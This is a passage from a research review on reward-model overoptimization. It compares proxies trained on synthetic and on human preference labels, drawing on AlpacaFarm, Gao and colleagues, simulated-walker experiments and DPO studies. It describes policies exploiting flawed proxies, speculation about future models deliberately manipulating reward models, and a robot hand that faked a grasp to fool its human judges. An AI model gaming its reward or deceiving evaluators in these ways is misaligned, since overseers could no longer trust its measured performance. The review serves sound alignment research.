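Even then, the guaranteed error shrinks only in proportion to n^(−k/(k+d)), ignoring logarithmic factors. Here n is the number of comparisons, d is the length of the embedding, and k is a constant that is larger for smoother rewards. With k = 4 and d = 2,000, a thousand times as much data would lower this term by 1.4%. Real reward models learn much faster, probably because preferences depend on far fewer than 2,000 independent properties. The theorem shows that the method converges, but it is little help in predicting how easy a particular gold model's labels are to learn.

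### Which errors matter most

If the proxy can't represent the gold score, the effect depends on which responses it scores wrongly. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) creates proxies by adding specific errors to the gold score. One proxy reverses the order of the best responses, and another reverses the order of the worst. The first looked acceptable under light optimization, but the policy's win rate collapsed as the KL divergence grew. The paper concludes that overoptimization comes mainly from errors among high-scoring responses.

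Suppose the proxy reverses the order of the top 10% of responses and ranks everything else correctly. It still orders 99% of random pairs correctly. Under best-of-n sampling, the selected response's average gold-score percentile peaks at about 93 when n = 25, then falls toward 90 as n increases. A proxy that reversed the bottom 10% instead would be just as accurate on random pairs, but best-of-n sampling would almost never select a misranked response once n was more than a few.

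*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which the proxy's score is 60% true acceptability and 40% a spurious quantity. The response that the proxy scores highest has a probability of only 2% before optimization, so the proxy's scores still correlate with acceptability overall. Best-of-100 sampling would select that response 87% of the time. This proxy has an approximation error and the linear proxy has only an estimation error, yet both fail because of rare responses that ordinary validation data barely covers. A researcher can't tell from a falling gold-score curve which kind of error is responsible.

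*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) also leaves the cause of overoptimization unclear. Some of its proxies, trained on deterministic labels from AlpacaFarm's gold model, overoptimized even without label noise. Overoptimization was more apparent with less training data, as we would expect from estimation error. But nobody knows whether the proxies could have represented the gold score, so approximation error may also have contributed.

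### Gold models from another family

Using gold and proxy models from different families reduces what they have in common. Recent scaling studies differ on this point.

| Study | Gold model | Proxies | How many times larger the gold model is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-3, 6B | GPT-3, 3M to 3B | 2 to 2,000 |
| Raychev and colleagues | Qwen3, 32B | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | 2 to 53 |
| Aouad and colleagues | Llama-3.3-Nemotron, 70B | Qwen3, 0.6B to 4B | 18 to 117 |

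Aouad and colleagues found that scaling can be regular even when the gold model and the proxy come from different families. For each dataset size M, they measured the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached, up to n = 8,192. With deterministic labels, a curve proportional to √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak for the smallest proxy and 97.2% for the 4B proxy. But they didn't test a gold model from the proxies' own family, Qwen3, so the experiment doesn't show whether one would have produced higher peaks or smaller declines.

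Raychev and colleagues acknowledge that their results could depend on the shared family. They found that proxies trained to answer directly usually produced better policies than proxies trained to reason first, when scored by a gold model that also answers directly. They suggest that as a policy drifts from the training data, fine-tuned judges may increasingly revert to the preferences of their original models. The gold model might then favor policies trained with the same kind of judge.

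As a partial check, Raychev and colleagues asked a second judge to compare the best responses from both kinds of policy in two settings. Policies trained with direct-answer proxies won 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 63%). The check is too small to confirm or rule out the gold model's ranking, and the second judge was also a Qwen3 model. They propose comparing the gold model with its own untuned parent, first on human stories and then on responses from early and late in training. If the two models agree more at each step, that would support their explanation.

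*RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models slightly favor text from their own base model's family, whatever preference data they were trained on. This matters when an experiment compares policies from different families. It should matter less for best-of-n sampling, where all the candidates come from one policy, although a reward model could still favor those most typical of its family.

None of these studies isolates the effect of a shared family. An experimenter could do so by having two gold models of similar size, from different families, label the same pairs of responses from the same policy, then training proxies from each family on each set of labels. If proxies in both families overoptimized less when the gold model came from their own family, the shared family would be the likely cause. Repeating the test with proxies matched for accuracy on held-out labels would show whether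 a shared family does anything beyond making the labels easier to learn.

### What Gao and colleagues say may not transfer

Gao and colleagues warn that their synthetic results might not carry over to real settings because reward models may be substantially correlated. They leave validating the synthetic setup to future work. All the reported experiments use prompts and policies from the InstructGPT project, though they mention visually similar results on WebGPT.

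They also don't expect their results to cover policies that deliberately manipulate the proxy, since their models were not capable enough to do this. They say the scaling laws may no longer hold if later models can.

Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their experiments is that they measure only how far optimization separates the proxy from the process that produced the labels. With human annotators, the labels can also differ from what people want. The paper cites a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball, because the people judging it could not tell the difference. A proxy that reproduced those people's choices perfectly would still reward the fake grasp. This can't happen in a synthetic experiment, because researchers define the gold score as what they want.

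## Do reward models trained on human labels overoptimize more than those trained on synthetic ones?

AlpacaFarm, the most direct comparison, suggests that reward models trained on human labels can overoptimize more. Under moderate optimization, these models overoptimized, while those trained on a single language model's labels did not. But the curves for human labels have only a few points, and the synthetic labels came from prompted language models, not from gold scores. Two other experiments compared human and synthetic labels without measuring overoptimization, and the differences they found could have causes other than the source of the labels.

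### One pipeline, three sources of labels

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) built a simulator of human feedback and tested it against real feedback. The researchers fine-tuned the 7B language model LLaMA on 10,000 demonstrations and had it write pairs of responses to 10,000 other instructions. Crowd workers picked the better response in each pair, at a total cost of about $3,000, and simulated annotators did the same.

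The team trained 7B proxies on each set of labels and optimized against the proxies using best-of-n sampling, PPO and expert iteration, which fine-tunes the policy on responses chosen by best-of-n sampling. They measured quality by win rate, the share of 805 test instructions on which a judge preferred the policy's response to one from Davinci003, an older OpenAI model.

The simulated labels came in two main versions. The first used a single GPT-4 prompt to judge every pair, without sampling randomness. The second used 13 annotators, built from three OpenAI models and various prompts, including two that asked for long or short responses. In this version, 25% of the labels were then flipped.

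AlpacaFarm's annotators choose the better of two responses without scoring either. Their labels may not be transitive, so a scalar proxy may be unable to represent them. AlpacaFarm therefore shows what happens when labels become more variable, but not when they come from a gold reward model.

### Equal agreement for different reasons

One person's label matched the majority vote of three other people 66% of the time. For the simulated annotators, the figure was 65%. The paper says in one place that this figure is for the single GPT-4 prompt and in another that it is for the 13 annotators without flips. By this measure, the simulated annotators could replace a person about as well as another person could.

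Dubois and colleagues measured how often a label differs from the majority of three other labels from the same source, and called this rate the variance. People and GPT-4 differ from the majority for different reasons.

| Source of labels | Variance | Overoptimization |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.35 | Yes |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 | No |
| 13 annotators | 0.26 | No |
| 13 annotators, 25% of labels flipped | 0.43 | Yes |

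GPT-4 gave nearly the same answers every time, so most of its disagreements with people must be systematic. With one of the best prompts, the majority of four GPT-4 labels still differed from the majority of four human labels on about a third of the pairs, although some of that difference comes from noise in the human vote. A proxy trained on GPT-4's labels learns a consistent preference that differs slightly from the human one.

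### What the curves show

With human labels, win rates rose at first and then fell as optimization continued. PPO did best after 40 to 80 of its 390 training steps, and best-of-n sampling at an n of around 16. With labels from the single GPT-4 prompt, the win rate was still rising at n = 1,024. In a presentation of the work, Dubois and colleagues describe the human result as "severe overfitting" and the GPT-4 result as "little to no overfitting".

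Optimization at n = 16 is very light. The KL formula gives 1.8, compared with 5.9 for n = 1,024. If human-labeled proxies usually fail this early, a synthetic study with clean labels could lead developers to optimize far too long.

However, the evidence that win rates decline with human labels is thin. With these labels, Dubois and colleagues tested PPO at only 40, 80 and 200 steps, and best-of-n sampling and expert iteration at only n = 4, 16 and 128. Expert iteration leveled off without a clear decline. They plot the falling win rates but give numbers only for the best ones, which were 55% for PPO and 51% for best-of-n sampling, up from 44% before optimization. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, which makes the standard error of the difference between two of them about 2.5 points, so a fall of less than five points could be chance.

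The three experiments also had different judges. People judged the policies trained on human labels, the 13 annotators judged those trained on their own flipped labels, and GPT-4 judged those trained on GPT-4 labels. Responses on the GPT-4 curve therefore kept improving by GPT-4's standards, but people might have seen a decline. Dubois and colleagues put the cost of human evaluation at $242 per model, so having people judge five points on the GPT-4 curve would have cost about $1,200.

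### Label noise or varied annotators?

Unlike the single GPT-4 prompt, the noisy simulator uses 13 annotators and flips some labels. In an appendix, Dubois and colleagues separated these two differences by adding label flips to the single prompt and removing them from the 13 annotators. They then ran best-of-n sampling against proxies trained on each version.

Without flips, the win rate kept rising with n for both the single prompt and the 13 annotators. With flips, overoptimization was strongest for the 13 annotators and also seemed to occur with the single prompt. Variety among annotators was therefore not enough to cause overoptimization in this range of n, but it may have added to the effect of the flips.

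The team also tried flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and overoptimization grew roughly with the rate. They chose 25% because it was the lowest of these rates that produced overoptimization. The simulated curves resemble the human ones partly because of this choice, so the resemblance is weak evidence that 25% flips are a realistic model of human labeling.

The variances suggest that a 25% flip rate is too high. If every pair is equally hard, annotators have the same chance of departing from the usual answer on each one, and a variance of 0.26 corresponds to a 20% chance. Flipping a quarter of the labels raises that chance to 35% and the variance to 0.43, the value that Dubois and colleagues measured. Matching the human variance of 0.35 would require flipping only about 12% of the labels. If annotators instead all agreed on some pairs and chose at random on the rest, it would require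 flipping about 15%.

Both figures are below 17.5%, the rate at which the simulator showed no overoptimization. If the team ran this test with the 13 annotators, as its purpose suggests, then simulated labels slightly noisier than human ones still did not reproduce the human decline. Human labels may contain something that random flips lack, such as biases that a proxy can exploit. People may also judge overoptimized responses more strictly than the simulated annotators do, or one of the few measured points may be misleading.

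The ablation can't separate the harm done by wrong labels from the harm of having too little data. Early in training, 10,000 labels with 25% flipped are about as informative as 2,500 correct ones. Gao and colleagues' proxies hardly beat chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, so a proxy trained on 2,500 clean GPT-4 labels might have overoptimized too.

### How well the simulator predicts human results

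The simulator was good at predicting which training methods people would prefer. Dubois and colleagues ranked methods and existing models by simulated win rate, then retrained the methods on human labels and ranked everything again by human win rate. The rank correlation was 0.98. Including existing models makes a high correlation easier to get, because any reasonable judge would place GPT-4 above an untuned LLaMA. Among the systems the team trained, the correlation was 0.94. The published win rates cover six such systems, and swapping one pair of neighbors in a ranking of six gives that value.

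Label noise was important for this success. Best-of-n sampling at n = 1,024 did much better than PPO with clean GPT-4 labels, but worse than PPO with human labels. If a simulator doesn't reproduce overoptimization, the method that optimizes hardest will rank highest in it.

Policies trained on human and simulated labels can fail in different ways even when the simulator ranks methods correctly. Before optimization, the average response was 278 characters long. With human labels, PPO's responses got shorter as overoptimization set in, averaging 683 characters after 40 steps, 624 after 80 and 496 after 200. With simulated labels, they grew from 638 characters after 20 steps to 863 after 80. The team had tuned the KL penalty separately for each kind of label, choosing a weight of 0.02 for human labels and 0.002 for simulated ones, which may explain some of the difference. A developer who reused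 the simulator's weight with human labels would have applied a penalty a tenth as large as the team's.

The largest discrepancy appeared when people judged policies trained on simulated labels.

| Labels used for training | Human win rate after PPO |
|---|---|
| Human | 55% |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| 13 annotators with flips | 43% |
| None (before PPO) | 44% |

PPO on the noisy simulated labels raised the win rate from 37% to 47% according to the simulated judges, but people rated the best policy trained this way no better than the starting model. An overoptimization study that used the simulated judges as ground truth would have recorded a ten-point improvement that people didn't see. This is a separate way synthetic experiments can understate overoptimization, and making the training labels noisier doesn't fix it.

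Human win rates are an imperfect standard too. The crowd workers preferred the longer response 62% of the time and the response with a list 69%. Stanford CRFM, the team's research center, cautions that the results are specific to the evaluation data and annotators, and that it doesn't know how much of PPO's gain came from style rather than accuracy. If part of it came from style, the human curve also understates overoptimization.

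### Training simulated walkers on human and synthetic labels

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a simulated two-legged figure, rather than a language model, to stand, walk or run. Their synthetic labeler followed the deterministic rule: it compared two clips of behavior and always preferred the one with the higher total reward. The reward came from a function that the task designers had written by hand instead of from a gold model.

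For the human labels, 50 people judged each pair of clips, and the majority vote set the label. Each person could also call a tie or say they couldn't tell. Each proxy learned from 100 new pairs in each of ten rounds, with the last round 190,000 steps into training. The policy then trained for another 310,000 steps without new labels.

Metcalf and colleagues divided each policy's return, its total reward under the hand-written function, by the return of a policy trained directly on that function. A value of 1 means that the policy trained on preferences did as well as the one trained on the true reward. For the first round, they also ran a separate test in which people and the synthetic labeler judged the same pairs.

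| Stage of training | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first round (separate test) | Human | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| | Synthetic | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Up to the last round | Human | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | Synthetic | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| After the last round | Human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Synthetic | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

Human labels led to better policies after the first round, when the figure mostly moved at random. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that ties helped. People often declared a tie, while the synthetic labeler always firmly preferred one clip, even when both showed aimless movement. This fits B-Pref, where a teacher that declared ties did better than an error-free one.

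After the last round, the synthetic labels had a clear advantage, especially for standing. Metcalf and colleagues think that people could no longer guide the policy well once its behavior resembled the goal, so the proxy generalized poorly to the best behavior.

### Why a lower return need not be overoptimization

The late gap isn't clear evidence of overoptimization, although the policy was training against a fixed proxy at that point. Metcalf and colleagues don't report whether the proxy scores kept rising. Under human labels, the average return relative to the ideal policy was higher after the last round than before it for walking and running, and about the same for standing. These figures don't show a decline, though an average over 310,000 steps could hide one at the end. The gap could also come from a proxy that was a poor guide from the start, in which case the policy would level off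 early without ever getting worse.

The return also favors synthetic labels in this comparison, because the same function produced both. The human labelers followed written instructions, and their idea of good walking could differ from the programmed one. The policy that learned to "walk" from their labels ran, with both feet leaving the ground. If people like that gait, the proxy has learned what they wanted, and the low return reflects a difference between their goal and the programmed one. Asking people to compare the final policies would have tested this.

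After the first round, the two groups also labeled different clips, since each policy produced its own behavior. A small early difference between the policies could therefore have changed all the later training data.

Random labeling errors are an unlikely explanation for the gap. If each person has a 60% chance of picking the better clip, and their errors are independent, a majority of 50 people will be right about 90% of the time. Annotators also agreed more as training went on. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last, just before the human-label policies fell behind. Training only on the 100 first-round pairs with the most agreement, rather than a random selection, made walking worse (from 0.87 to 0.56) and running only slightly better (from 1.01 to 1.08).

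The AlpacaFarm experiment suggests that the main difference between human and synthetic labels is noise, whereas the experiment by Metcalf and colleagues suggests that it is what people were judging. The two findings are compatible because AlpacaFarm used individual crowd workers' labels, while Metcalf and colleagues averaged away most of the individual variation. Metcalf and colleagues also note that, in an earlier comparison, Christiano and colleagues (2017) found that results with human feedback depended on the task.

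### DPO on human and GPT-4 preferences

Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2024), in *The Paradox of Preference*, used a dataset of 5,240 chatbot conversations with preferences from both humans and GPT-4-Turbo. They trained the 7B model Zephyr on each set of labels with DPO and tested the resulting models on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers from 1 to 10.

The model trained on GPT-4-Turbo's labels scored 6.99. The one trained on human labels scored 6.72, slightly below Zephyr's 6.75 before this training. Because GPT-4 might give higher scores to a model trained on labels from a GPT-4 model, the researchers also had three annotators compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them. By majority vote, the model trained on GPT-4-Turbo's labels won 63 of 160 comparisons, the one trained on human labels won 46, and 51 were ties. If the two models were equally good, a difference at least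 this large would occur about 10% of the time.

The advantage may come from the training settings. DPO has a parameter that works like the weight of a KL penalty, and the researchers used the default of 0.1 for both models. When they tuned it for the human-label model only, that model's score rose to 7.18, above the untuned GPT-4-Turbo model's 6.99.

The best value was 0.00625, a sixteenth of the default, which lets the policy move further from its starting point. If every training pair had the average final loss, the tuned policy would have separated the two responses in a pair by about 225 units of log-probability relative to the starting model, and the untuned policy by about 35. If the untuned policy had been overoptimized in the usual sense, letting it move further should have made it worse. Devanathan and colleagues nevertheless describe the tuning as a remedy for overfitting to human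 labels, although their abstract reports no overfitting with either kind of label.

Their own noise test gives a stronger reason for caution. They flipped part of each set of labels and retrained the models.

| Share of labels flipped | MT-Bench, GPT-4-Turbo labels | MT-Bench, human labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.99 | 6.72 |
| 25% | 7.01 | 6.73 |
| 50% | 7.08 | 6.70 |
| 75% | 6.98 | 6.58 |

Flipping half of the labels at random makes them random, whoever provided them. The two models in the 50% row were therefore both trained on random labels, yet their scores differ by 0.38, more than the 0.27 between the models trained on the original labels. Something other than the content of the labels must have caused the 0.38 difference, and it could also have caused the 0.27 difference. On a much larger dataset with GPT-4 labels, flipping 50% of the labels did lower the score, from 7.23 to 6.40,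 so the small number of conversations may explain why flipping had little effect here.

Even a reliable difference would be weak evidence about overoptimization, since DPO has no separate proxy score to compare with true quality. The researchers tested the models at four points during training. With human labels and the default setting, the score rose from 6.64 to 6.74 and then fell to 6.72. That decline is far too small to interpret, given the results with random labels.

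### Could synthetic experiments overstate the problem?

AlpacaFarm provides the best evidence here that experiments with clean synthetic labels understate overoptimization, at least compared with using one crowd worker's label per pair. But published synthetic experiments often include other features that could exaggerate overoptimization.

Many of the proxies are tiny, and Gao and colleagues found that larger ones are more robust. Developers can use much larger reward models, so the curves for small proxies may overstate how much those models overoptimize.

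*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defends using small proxies by treating human judgment as a very large reward model that no proxy can reproduce exactly. On this view, a small proxy that approximates a large gold model is a scaled-down version of a large proxy that approximates human judgment. This is reasonable if the proxy's size relative to its target is what matters, but nobody can measure the size of the "human reward model" to check the comparison.

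AlpacaFarm answers the objection more concretely. Its proxies had 7 billion parameters, as many as the policy, and those trained on human labels were still overoptimized at a small n. But they learned from only 10,000 comparisons, less than a sixth of the number that Stiennon and colleagues released. More human labels would probably have delayed the decline, so AlpacaFarm's curve for human labels may be too pessimistic for a developer with a large labeling budget.

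Synthetic studies also optimize unusually hard. Few developers would draw 60,000 responses to answer one prompt, as Gao and colleagues did, or run most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. A decline that begins only at such extremes has little practical importance. The measured curve can be accurate, yet a study's headline result can be a large drop in gold score that developers would never reach. The position of the peak matters more, and in AlpacaFarm the peak came much earlier with human labels than with clean GPT-4 labels.

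To add noise, Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of their labels, the same rate as AlpacaFarm's simulator, whose labels were noisier than the human ones. Experiments that use this rate may show more overoptimization than human labels of similar quality would cause, even if experiments with no noise show less.

A policy can also decline steeply when its proxy is trained on clean labels from a learned judge. In one of Raychev and colleagues' runs, a policy trained with a 4B proxy that reasons before answering reached a rating of 803 from the gold model, then fell to 501 by step 460. The ratings use the Elo scale from chess, so the 302-point gap means the earlier policy would win about 85% of comparisons. Another policy, trained with a 4B proxy that answers directly and learned from the same gold model's labels, peaked at 961. The two proxies differed in both training method and answer format,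 so how a proxy learns from its labels can matter a great deal even when the labels come from the same source. Only the gold model measured this decline, so people might have noticed it earlier, later or not at all.
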